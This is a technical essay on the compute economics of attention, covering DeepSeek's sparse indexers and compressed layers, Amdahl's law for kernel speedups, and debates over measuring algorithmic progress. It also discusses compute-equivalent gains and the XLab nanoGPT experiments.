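The sum runs over the indexer's heads. Each head has its own query, but they all share one short key per token. The weight w is learned. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and takes much less compute than the exponential in softmax. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

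DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus, in two stages. It first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps, on 2.1 billion tokens, to match the main attention weights, summed over all heads and rescaled to add up to one. It then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The indexer continued to learn from the main attention, and the rest of the model learned only from predicting the next token.

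Token selection seems to find details more reliably than block selection. Wei and colleagues trained two versions of their model that differed only in this respect, each selecting 1,024 tokens. Selecting single tokens instead of blocks raised the score from 49.6 to 56.1 on RULER-v2, a set of retrieval tasks, and from 12.9 to 21.1 on a test of finding two items in a long conversation. But the score on NoLiMa, the retrieval test mentioned earlier, fell from 40.3 to 38.4.

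DeepSeek saw no substantial loss of quality in the sparse model compared with V3.1-Terminus. The two models had the same post-training and received very similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, the sparse model scored four points higher. But it was trained on almost a trillion more tokens, which may have offset some of the damage from sparsity.

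The indexer still scores every earlier token. During decoding, V3.2's main attention has 128 heads, each using 576 numbers for the score and 512 for the value, so it takes 2 × 128 × (576 + 512) ≈ 279,000 FLOPs for each entry it reads. The indexer has 64 heads of size 128, so it takes 2 × 64 × 128 ≈ 16,000 FLOPs per entry, about a seventeenth as many. With 2,048 selected tokens, the main attention needs about 0.6 billion FLOPs per layer, however long the text is. The indexer needs 2.1 billion at 131,072 tokens and 17 billion at a million, so in long texts choosing the tokens takes far more arithmetic than reading them.

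*IndexCache* (2026) identifies the same problem and reuses one layer's selection in other layers. Fu, Wang and Li (2026), in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention*, avoid scanning altogether. Their model assigns each arriving token to a few heads, and each head stores and reads only its own tokens. With 8 of 32 heads active, a new token reads about a sixteenth as many entries as it would if all 32 heads read everything. Fu and colleagues have tested this only on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters.

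### The two layer types of DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 makes the indexer cheaper by merging tokens before it scores them. The model alternates between two types of layer:

- Compressed Sparse Attention merges every 4 tokens into one entry. An indexer scores the entries, and the main attention reads the best 1,024 of them in V4-Pro or the best 512 in V4-Flash.
- Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, without an indexer.

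The merged entries are weighted averages, and the model learns to compute the weights from the tokens. In the first type of layer, each entry draws on 8 tokens and overlaps with the previous one, so information at the edge of a group can go into two entries. Both types also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed. According to vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, this is necessary because a token can't read an entry that includes later tokens. Without these uncompressed tokens, it couldn't see the unfinished group it belongs to.

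At 1,048,576 tokens, the first type of layer scores 262,144 entries and reads 1,024 of them. The second has only 8,192 entries, few enough to read in full. The two complement each other, since the first retrieves fairly precise details from a few places while the second covers the whole context coarsely.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOPs per token and 10% of its KV cache, even though V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, needs 10% of V3.2's FLOPs per token. V3.2 was trained for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the comparison is at a length it wasn't built for.

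DeepSeek converts these FLOPs to 8-bit equivalents, because chips perform low-precision operations faster. V4's indexer uses 4-bit numbers, while V3.2's uses 8-bit ones. If every operation counts equally, the published dimensions imply that V4-Pro needs 26% of V3.2's FLOPs and V4-Flash 12%. If a 16-bit operation counts as two 8-bit ones and a 4-bit operation as half of one, the shares are 26–27% and 10%, in line with DeepSeek's figures. The weighting makes little difference for V4-Pro, but it lowers V4-Flash's share by about a sixth.

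vLLM calculates that the cache at this length takes up 83.9 GiB for V3.2 and 9.62 GiB for V4-Pro if both store 16-bit numbers. In V4-Pro, each layer of the first type, which selects entries, takes up 320 MiB and each layer of the second type only 8 MiB, so the first type accounts for nearly all of the model's cache.

### Savings at 4,000 tokens and at a million

The table uses the same counting method to show how much arithmetic one new token takes at different positions in a text. The full-attention column shows V3.2 without its indexer and selection. All operations count equally.

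| Position of the token | Full attention (billion FLOPs) | V3.2 (billion FLOPs) | V4-Pro (billion FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 144 | 113 | 109 |
| 131,072 | 2,300 | 240 | 133 |
| 1,048,576 | 17,900 | 1,160 | 304 |

Sparse attention reduces total FLOPs per token by a factor of 15 at a million tokens but only 1.3 at 4,096. The gain is small in short texts partly because applying the weights takes 74 billion FLOPs in V3.2 wherever the token is, which is half the total at 4,096 tokens. Sparse attention also still reads 2,048 tokens, which is half of such a text. V4-Pro saves only 4% compared with V3.2 at this length because its larger number of active parameters offsets most of its savings in attention.

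The time saved can be smaller still. For short prompts, DeepSeek runs V3.2 with a dense kernel that computes attention for all tokens and masks those the indexer didn't select, because this is faster than reading scattered entries.

Nawrot and colleagues found the same dependence on length in the Qwen 2.5 models. Having each query read a fifth of the tokens cuts prefill FLOPs by a factor of 1.5 at 16,000 tokens and 2.8 at 128,000. In decoding, the savings also depend on the number of users. With one user, most memory traffic comes from reading weights, and the KV cache accounts for 7% at 16,000 tokens and 35% at 128,000. With 64 users, each read of the weights serves all of them, so the cache accounts for 80–97% of traffic, and reading a fifth of it cuts traffic by a factor of 2.8 to 4.7.

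The savings in training compute also depend on sequence length. Sparse attention would save little in a pretraining run on sequences of 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with dense attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion tokens and introduced sparse attention when it extended the sequences to 64,000 tokens.

### What sparsity costs in quality

At a fixed compute budget, a developer can run a small model with full attention or a larger one with sparse attention. Nawrot and colleagues compared these options for models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using six methods that add sparse attention to an existing model without retraining it. They tested the models on nine tasks, with texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens.

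For long texts, a larger sparse model was better than a smaller dense one. With Qwen 2.5 at 128,000 tokens, every configuration that gave the best average performance for the resources it used was highly sparse. The best ones for prefill computed between a fifth and a fifteenth of the attention scores, while a twentieth was too few. In decoding, computing even a twentieth was better than switching to a smaller dense model. Gemma 3 gained less from sparse prefill because its sliding windows had already removed much of the attention computation.

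These averages combine tasks with very different results. Models answered a single question about one document almost as well with a twentieth of the attention. They were noticeably less accurate at finding several facts with a fifth to a tenth of it. On tasks such as following a chain of references or checking every chapter of a story, some methods got worse even with half or a third of the attention.

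Larger models tolerated sparsity better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones. With attention cut to a twentieth, the 72-billion-parameter model lost 20 percentage points of accuracy on the easy tasks, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost 50. On the hard tasks, the large model lost 21 points and the small one only 3, partly because the small model's accuracy was lower to begin with. Tests that a model passes easily are therefore a poor guide to how much sparsity will hurt it on difficult work.

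Longer texts tolerate more sparsity, but the number of tokens a model must read still grows. To keep the relative loss near 20%, the models in the study had to read about a tenth of a 16,000-token text (roughly 1,600 tokens), a fifteenth at 32,000 (roughly 2,200) and a twentieth at 64,000 (roughly 3,300). This suggests that a fixed budget, such as V3.2's 2,048 tokens, becomes less adequate as texts get longer. The result may not carry over fully, because V3.2 learned to work with its selection and the models in the study did not.

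An alternative is to let the number of tokens vary. *Faster Than Flash* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) scans a 2-bit copy of the keys and keeps every block with a score close enough to the estimated maximum. Its stricter setting is meant to drop only tokens with less than 0.7% of the largest attention weight. The method therefore reads more tokens for a query that needs many passages than for one that focuses on a single passage. On a consumer GPU, the attention kernel was up to 11.6 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, and the whole model generated up to 2.37 times as many tokens per second.

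Matched training runs give more direct evidence about models designed to be sparse. After the same training, Wei and colleagues' HySparse2 scored 58.5 on RULER-v2 at 256,000 tokens, against 35.7 for their sliding-window baseline. At a million tokens, it uses a fifth of the baseline's prefill FLOPs, partly because prompt processing can skip the upper half of the model. Its full-attention layers also select the tokens that the sparse layers attend to, so the model doesn't need a separate indexer.

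There is less evidence at a million tokens. On a test that requires finding eight items in a long conversation, V4-Pro scores above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but 0.59 at a million. Without a full-attention model of the same size and training to compare it with, we can't tell how much of this decline comes from compression and how much from the difficulty of very long texts.

Long reasoning is also demanding because the model has to return to its own earlier steps. *LOCKS* (Hwang, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that could read only 64 tokens per head at each step. Even with those tokens selected by exact attention scores, the model solved 56% of the problems in a standard mathematics set and none from the 2026 AIME, a harder competition. With 512 tokens and Hwang's approximate selection method, it matched its full-attention score on the AIME problems.

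## From a faster kernel to a cheaper model

Most published speedups for attention kernels cover attention alone. A training run also multiplies tokens by weights, exchanges data between GPUs and updates the parameters, and a faster attention kernel does not speed up any of these steps.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, converts a speedup of one part into a speedup of the whole. Suppose attention takes a fraction a of the running time and a new kernel makes it s times as fast. A run that used to take 1 unit of time now takes (1 − a) + a/s, so:

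overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If attention takes 10% of the running time, a kernel that is 2.7 times as fast cuts the total to 0.9 + 0.1/2.7 = 0.937 of the original, which makes the run about 7% faster. If attention takes 60%, the same kernel cuts the total to 0.4 + 0.6/2.7 = 0.622 of the original, which makes the run about 61% faster.

| Attention's share of the time | Kernel 1.3 times as fast | Kernel 2.7 times as fast | Kernel that takes no time |
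|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.16 | 1.61 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.26 | 2.31 | 10 |

Each improvement also leaves less time for the next one to save. After the 2.7-fold speedup, attention's share falls from 60% to 36%, and a second speedup of the same size makes the run only 29% faster.

The fraction a is a share of time, which can differ a lot from the share of FLOPs. In the 8-billion-parameter example, attention accounts for about 13% of training FLOPs at 8,192 tokens. If attention ran at 14% utilisation, as the plain version does on an H100, and everything else ran at 50%, attention would take 35% of the training time.

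### Training times for BERT and GPT-2

Dao and colleagues trained whole models with the first version of FlashAttention on eight A100s. They compared it with NVIDIA's code for BERT, a 2018 Google model for analysing text, and with two widely used implementations of OpenAI's GPT-2, one from Hugging Face and one from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM.

| Model | Sequence length | Compared with | Old time | New time | Speedup |
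|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 512 | NVIDIA's record | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 1.15 |
| GPT-2 small | 1,024 | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 1,024 | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7 |

The results for GPT-2 medium allow a rough check of Amdahl's law. In the measurement described earlier, attention time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, a factor of 5.7. Based on the memory traffic, these times appear to be for one layer and a batch of 65,536 tokens. GPT-2 medium has about 350 million parameters in 24 layers, so the usual formula gives 5.7 trillion FLOPs per layer for the work outside attention. An A100 running at 40–50% utilisation needs 37 to 46 milliseconds for that, so plain attention took about half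 of the total time. Amdahl's law then predicts an overall speedup of 1.6 to 1.8, and the measured speedup over Megatron-LM was 1.7. The match is partly luck, since Megatron-LM had already fused some of the steps in attention and the estimate ignores many small operations.

The threefold speedup over Hugging Face is harder to credit to faster attention, because attention would have had to take up 81% of the training time. Megatron-LM, which did not use FlashAttention, trained the same model almost twice as fast as Hugging Face, so much of the threefold gain probably came from avoiding other inefficiencies in Hugging Face's code.

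BERT gained less because its texts were half as long and NVIDIA had already tuned the code to set a record on MLPerf, an industry speed benchmark. Dao and colleagues had built their own kernel from a fused attention kernel in an NVIDIA library. The BERT result is also noisy, since training times varied by about a minute and a half between runs and the average saving was only 2.6 minutes.

More recent kernels can make even less difference to a whole training run. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error on eight H100s. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by one of the competitors, estimates that switching to FlashAttention-3 saved about 3 seconds of a run that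 took just under 3 minutes, or less than 2%. By then there was little attention computation left to speed up, because eight of the model's ten attention layers used short windows, which started at 128 tokens and never exceeded 768. Adjusting the windows during training saved about 4 seconds, slightly more than the new kernel did.

An earlier record in the same contest gained 30% from FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates efficient kernels for attention patterns that programmers define. METR classifies this as a shallow contribution because, although FlexAttention is sophisticated software, the competitor only had to adopt it.

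### The choice of baseline

Zadouri and colleagues report that, on the same chip, FlashAttention-4 is up to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton but at most 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of NVIDIA's cuDNN library.

The table applies the largest reported speedup over each baseline to a hypothetical prefill pass in which attention takes 20 milliseconds with FlashAttention-4 and everything else takes 80.

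| Baseline | FlashAttention-4's speedup | Attention time with the baseline | Total time | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | 3.6 | 72 ms | 152 ms | 1.52 |
| Triton | 2.7 | 54 ms | 134 ms | 1.34 |
| cuDNN 9.13 | 1.3 | 26 ms | 106 ms | 1.06 |
| cuDNN 9.19 | about 1 | 20 ms | 100 ms | about 1 |

A slow baseline raises the overall speedup by increasing both s and a. The value of a increases because a slow kernel takes up more of the original running time.

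Triton is a weak baseline on Blackwell chips. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* explains that fast attention on these chips requires a long pipeline in which different warps do different jobs, and that FlexAttention's Triton code could not express such a pipeline. On the H100, the gap between the Triton code and the best kernels had been small enough for many researchers to accept. The 2.7-fold figure therefore partly measures how poorly older software suits the new chip. The figure also varies between versions of the paper that reports it, and the abstract of the conference version gives a maximum of 2.4.

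FlashAttention-3 would be the natural comparison, but it doesn't run on a B200 because it uses some H100 instructions that the B200 doesn't support.

For a forecast, the best baseline is whatever developers would otherwise have used. In the example, a company that relied on cuDNN 9.13 gained 6%, and one that relied on Triton gained 34%. Comparing FlashAttention-4 with the newest cuDNN would misleadingly suggest no gain, because Zadouri and colleagues helped NVIDIA build their techniques into that version.

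### Keeping utilisation level

Even a correctly measured speedup of a whole training run may not count as algorithmic progress. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that kernel work mostly keeps utilisation from falling as chips get faster and clusters get larger. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience of training language models, puts FlashAttention in a category he calls "optimizations", along with lower-precision arithmetic and better ways of dividing work among GPUs. If a company trained at 40% utilisation last year and trains at 40% this year on a bigger cluster, its engineers may have worked hard to prevent a drop, but from outside the company appears to have more compute and no better algorithms.

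Published figures support him. A commenter on the essay collected utilisation figures for large training runs: 30% on a single V100 in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55% on 12,000 GPUs in 2024 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 on 32,000 H100s in 2025. There is no clear upward trend, though developers calculate utilisation in different ways. The V100 had a peak of 125 TFLOP/s, so 30% was about 38 TFLOP/s per chip, while Llama 4's 39% was about 386 TFLOP/s. Faster chips account for a factor of 7.9 in this tenfold increase, and higher utilisation for only 1.3.

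Work on kernels can have an effect even when utilisation stays level, since older kernels such as FlashAttention-2 use a much smaller share of a newer chip's capacity. Another commenter pointed out that hardware and software progress are hard to separate, because a new chip's features only help once programmers have rewritten their software to use them.

Byrnes's second argument is that optimisations have a limit, since utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit. A developer at 40% utilisation can improve efficiency by at most a factor of 2.5 on the same chips with the same arithmetic. If efficiency were improving fourfold each year through utilisation alone, the developer would reach that limit in eight months.

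The room for improvement again depends on the baseline. Byrnes guesses that optimisations could make a careless early implementation about 20 times as fast, and one that developers had already worked on for several months perhaps three times as fast. Two analyses of GPT-2 training show a similar contrast. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training GPT-2 on fixed hardware has become 707 times as fast since 2019, including gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. Whitfill estimates that FLOP efficiency improved roughly 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. The remaining factor of about 20 would come from running the arithmetic faster. But *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) finds that in the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, reductions in FLOPs explain most of the reductions in time, and other software improvements look minor. Programmers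 had probably made most of the easy optimisations before the contest began.

The ceiling argument doesn't cover everything that more efficient attention makes possible. With plain attention, a long text can exceed the GPU's memory, in which case there is no old running time to compare with the new one. Byrnes puts methods that make long contexts practical, such as smaller KV caches, in a separate category, which he considers very important but doesn't know how to quantify. The limit on utilisation also doesn't apply to sparse attention, which reduces the arithmetic instead of performing it faster.

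### Counting the same gain twice

Byrnes's main concern for forecasting is double counting. In his example, a company trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. The larger cluster has problems with communication between chips, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers fix this and bring utilisation back to 60%. Suppose that the company doubled its cluster from 10,000 chips to 20,000, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

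| Stage | Chips | Utilisation | Useful FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10,000 | 60% | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| After the purchase | 20,000 | 40% | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| After the software fix | 20,000 | 60% | 12 × 10¹⁸ |

The company can now do twice as much useful computation as before. The engineers can fairly say that they made training 1.5 times as fast, because 60 / 40 = 1.5. But a forecaster who multiplies a doubling of compute by an algorithmic gain of 1.5 gets a threefold increase, which is too high because it includes the recovery from 40% to 60% but not the fall from 60% to 40%. If the same thing happened with three successive clusters, the true increase would be eightfold and the estimate 27-fold.

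The same can happen with numerical precision. If a new chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, engineers still have to find a way to train in 8 bits without harming the model. A forecaster can add the benefit of that work separately if they measure compute growth by the chip's 16-bit peak, but the 8-bit peak already includes it.

Whether an efficiency gain belongs in a forecast of algorithmic progress therefore depends on how the forecaster measures compute:

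| Measure of compute | What it already includes | What the forecaster can add |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | Neither faster chips nor better software | Cheaper and faster chips, changes in utilisation, better algorithms and data |
| Chips × peak FLOP/s | Faster chips | Changes in utilisation, better algorithms and data |
| Training FLOPs (6 × parameters × tokens) | Faster chips and changes in utilisation | Better algorithms and data |

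Most public estimates of training compute are in FLOPs. If FlashAttention lets a developer train on more tokens in the same number of days, the extra tokens already raise the FLOP count.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses a broader definition of progress. He calls an innovation a "compute multiplier" of 2 if it lets a company reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The innovation can be a change to the model's architecture or a way of running the model more efficiently on the hardware, and he adds that new generations of chips have the same effect. He writes that every leading AI company regularly finds multipliers, often around 1.2, sometimes around 2 and very occasionally around 10.

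This treatment of kernels is correct in dollars. If a company raises utilisation on a fixed cluster from 40% to 60%, a training run that would have cost $90 million costs $60 million, a multiplier of 1.5. The treatment is also correct when a forecaster counts chips and assumes that utilisation would otherwise have stayed at its starting level. In Byrnes's example, multiplying 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation by 1.5 gives the right answer. The forecaster counts the gain twice only by starting from 60%, or from a FLOP count that already reflects the improvement.

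Amodei cites a 2020 paper by his team, which estimated that algorithmic progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.68 a year. He notes that this figure leaves out hardware and the efficiency of running models on it, and he thinks progress has probably sped up since. He guesses that the number is now "maybe ~4x/year".

Byrnes finds this hard to believe, because fourfold progress every year for seven years would multiply to about 16,000. Commenters objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, but Byrnes maintained that Amodei's account still implies a factor of at least 3,000 over those seven years, or 3.1-fold a year. Since optimisations can only improve efficiency so much, he concludes that Amodei is probably counting some of them twice.

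The essay gives only limited support for that conclusion. Amodei offers the fourfold rate as a guess about the present, and elsewhere he ties it to falls in cost during 2023 and 2024. Two years at that rate compound to a factor of 16. The passage is also unclear about whether the rate includes cheaper computing. If it does, software accounts for less of the gain. Byrnes quotes an Epoch AI estimate that FLOPs per dollar rise by 30% a year. Dividing 4 by 1.3 leaves a factor of about 3.1 a year for everything else, which may include better training data.

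Amodei also uses the figure to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train, but not surprisingly so. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet and other leading American models should cost a third or a quarter as much. He judges DeepSeek-V3 to be about a factor of 2 weaker than those models on the same scale, so a cost about eight times lower would have been on trend. He does the whole calculation in dollars and avoids double counting by not multiplying the fourfold rate by growth in compute.

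The risk is that someone else will multiply the figure by the growth in training FLOPs. If the fourfold rate includes a 30% yearly gain from hardware, this mistake alone makes the result 3.7 times too high after five years, and any utilisation gains in the figure increase the error.

Amodei writes that companies put all of the savings into training smarter models, because more capable systems are so valuable. A faster kernel may then show up as a larger training run at the same price, which looks like growth in compute in a FLOP-based dataset.

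### The 600-fold saving of nanochat

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 reflects several kinds of progress at once. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now develops nanochat, a small open-source system for training language models. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. By January 2026, a model trained with nanochat for 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73, could beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

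Byrnes guesses at a breakdown, which he did not check in detail. The factors multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimisations, including FlashAttention | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better training data | 8 | 33% |
| Total | 600 | 100% |

Byrnes calculated the hardware factor by extending the general trend of 30% a year over seven years, not from the machines in the comparison. By Karpathy's figures, chip-hours fell from 5,376 to 24, a factor of about 220, and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3. The drop in chip-hours reflects faster chips as well as better software, algorithms and data, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

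Byrnes's large factor for data is plausible because CORE tests knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat uses web pages selected for educational content. A comparison of how well the models predict a fixed set of texts would probably attribute less of the improvement to data.

The factor of 2.5 for optimisations may be too high. A commenter noted that TPUs typically reach about 95% of their peak speed in matrix multiplication, compared with 60% for GPUs, so OpenAI's original run may have been fairly efficient. If OpenAI had trained at 30% utilisation, a 2.5-fold gain from utilisation alone would require nanochat to reach 75%, well above what developers report for large training runs.

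## Compute-equivalent gain and why FlashAttention scores about one

Byrnes breaks the GPT-2 saving into factors for kernels, learning algorithms and data, all on a single scale, but each factor is a guess. Forecasters who want a measured figure usually use the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, coined the term for techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. These techniques help on different benchmarks, and five extra percentage points can mean much more on one benchmark than on another. Training compute offers a common unit because performance rises fairly predictably with it. The calculation has four steps:

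1. Train a model with the old method on an amount of compute C and measure its performance.
2. Use the same C with the new method and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that the old method would need to reach the new performance.
4. Divide: CEG = C′ / C.

The training has to be compute-optimal, so that C is the least compute that reaches the measured performance. Otherwise a badly trained baseline would make the new method look better than it is.

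Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can call a calculator and a search engine, outperforms GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took more than 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG of these tools is above 20 on those benchmarks.

They list the cost of running the model separately from the CEG. Asking a model to reason step by step has a CEG above 9 but makes each answer about 10 times as expensive. Generating 100 solutions and letting a second model choose the best has a CEG above 26 but costs 200 times as much. The CEG also excludes savings from cheaper inference, so it leaves out the main benefit of multi-query attention, which helps almost entirely in decoding.

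### Reading the gain off a loss curve

Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at only one scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the gain as a function f of compute. A model trained with the new method on C / f(C) FLOPs matches a model trained with the old method on C FLOPs.

Plotting a method's loss (prediction error) against training compute gives a falling curve. To find the gain, we pick a loss, read from each curve the compute needed to reach it, and divide the old method's compute by the new one's. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the transformer and the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard for language before the transformer. The compute figures below are approximate values from their fitted curves.

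| Loss | Transformer | LSTM | CEG of the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs | 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 7.9 |
| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 29 |

The gain grows because the transformer's curve is steeper. Above a floor of 1.9, which no model can get below, the fitted losses are:

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

If the LSTM with compute C reaches the same loss as the transformer with compute C / f(C), then the gain f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. If the two loss exponents were the same, f would be constant.

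Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how scale dependence affects testing. A scale-independent innovation that gives a 2x gain at 10¹⁵ FLOPs still gives 2x at 10²⁵, so developers need to test it at only one size. The gain from a scale-dependent innovation could grow from 2x to 1,000x over the same range, and developers have to test at many sizes to see how it changes.

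### Why an exact kernel scores one

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) compares the FLOPs that two methods need to reach the same loss. FlashAttention computes the same function as plain attention, so the model has the same loss after the same number of training steps, apart from rounding. The required FLOPs are also the same, so the two methods have the same curve of loss against FLOPs, and f(C) = 1 at every scale.

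Counting the FLOPs that the chip actually performs would lower the score slightly because recomputation adds arithmetic to the backward pass, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. In the 8-billion-parameter example, it adds about 2% to training FLOPs at 8,192 tokens and 11% at 131,072. The CEG would then be 0.98 and 0.90, even though nearly every developer is right to use the kernel.

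Kernels like FlashAttention produce results mathematically identical to those of standard attention. This fixes their score at 1, and it also means nobody has to train a large model to find out whether the results are as good. A few forward and backward passes are enough, although testing at scale can take a lot of hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists FlashAttention and Korthikanti and colleagues' selective recomputation among the innovations that needed negligible FLOPs to develop.

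### Seven innovations on one scale

Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab estimated CEGs for seven innovations, including three changes to attention. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) is a team member's account of the project. The team wanted to know whether AI could keep improving if developers had limited access to chips. They called innovations compute-independent if they help at every scale, and compute-dependent if they help only, or mostly, at large scales.

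The team first derived estimates from published results:

| Innovation | CEG | Speedup, listed separately | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50 | | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11 | | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | 4.8–7 | | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 12.1 in the decoder, 1.13 in the encoder | Dependent |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.7 | | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | | Independent |
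| FlashAttention | 1 | 2–4 | Independent |

Rotary position embeddings encode a token's position by rotating its query and key. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each token's vector to keep training stable.

The team acknowledged that FlashAttention's score of 1 understates its value and reported the 2- to 4-fold speedup as the more useful figure. That speedup is for attention alone, compared with PyTorch's standard version. *Not All Attention Is Equal* gives a slightly lower range of 2- to 3-fold. The speedup for a whole training run is smaller, by Amdahl's law.

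### The nanoGPT experiments

To check these estimates, the team trained small versions of GPT-2 with nanoGPT, Karpathy's earlier training code. Josephson's article describes one model with about 165 million parameters, but the team's revised paper describes two, with about 50 million and 110 million. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, while a full nanoGPT run takes around 600,000. The team left out mixture of experts because it was too demanding at this scale.

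The target was the loss of the unmodified model after its last step. The score is a ratio of steps:

CEG = 50,000 / steps the modified model needed to reach the target

If the modified model never reached the target loss, the team instead took its best loss, found how many steps the unmodified model had needed to reach that loss, and divided that number by the modified model's steps.

| Change | Lowest loss, 50 million | CEG | Lowest loss, 110 million | CEG |
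|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.799 | 1.00 | 3.542 | 1.00 |
| FlashAttention | 3.794 | 1.06 | 3.532 | 1.00 |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 0.67 | 3.535 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 0.52 | 3.418 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 3.725 | 1.84 | 3.498 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 3.725 | 1.87 | 3.398 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary embeddings | 3.656 | 3.48 | 3.287 | 1.80 |

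FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, speedups of 1.28 and 1.51 times. This small experiment therefore reproduces the puzzle, because FlashAttention's compute-equivalent gain was exactly 1 despite the time it saved.

The smaller model's score of 1.06 shows how noisy the measure is. An exact kernel can't improve what the model learns, but a chance difference of 0.005 in the loss still moved the score by 6%. Differences of that size between the other methods mean little without repeated runs.

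The larger model's scores for multi-query and sparse attention contradict the team's definition. Both modified models ended with a lower loss than the unmodified one, so they must have reached the target within 50,000 steps. Their scores therefore can't be below 1, but the table gives 0.93 and 0.96. The fallback doesn't explain this, since it applies only to a model that misses the target. The discrepancy is large for sparse attention. Its loss of 3.418 lies between those of layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, which scored 1.42 and 1.35. Either the losses or the scores must be wrong, and the published figures don't show which.

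This matters because the team bases its argument on the rise in these scores from 0.52 to 0.96, which it takes as a sign that sparse attention hurts small models and becomes neutral as they grow. If the losses are right, the method had already become clearly helpful at 110 million parameters, which would be stronger evidence that its value depends on scale.

Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Multi-query attention's score rose by a factor of 1.38 while the model grew by a factor of 2.2. If that continued, a model 1,000 times as large as the bigger one would have a CEG of about 16, and nothing about sharing keys and values makes that plausible. The slight rise in perplexity that Shazeer measured is equivalent to an increase in loss of about 0.01. On Gundlach and colleagues' transformer curve, that increase corresponds to about 7% of training compute, which gives a CEG near 0.93.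 This conversion is rough because the two studies used different data.

The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods also changed with model size. Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings both gave smaller gains in the larger model, and the gain from combining them with FlashAttention fell from 3.48 in the smaller model to 1.80 in the larger one. Josephson's article quotes a combined gain of about 3.5, which matches only the revised paper's result for the smaller model.

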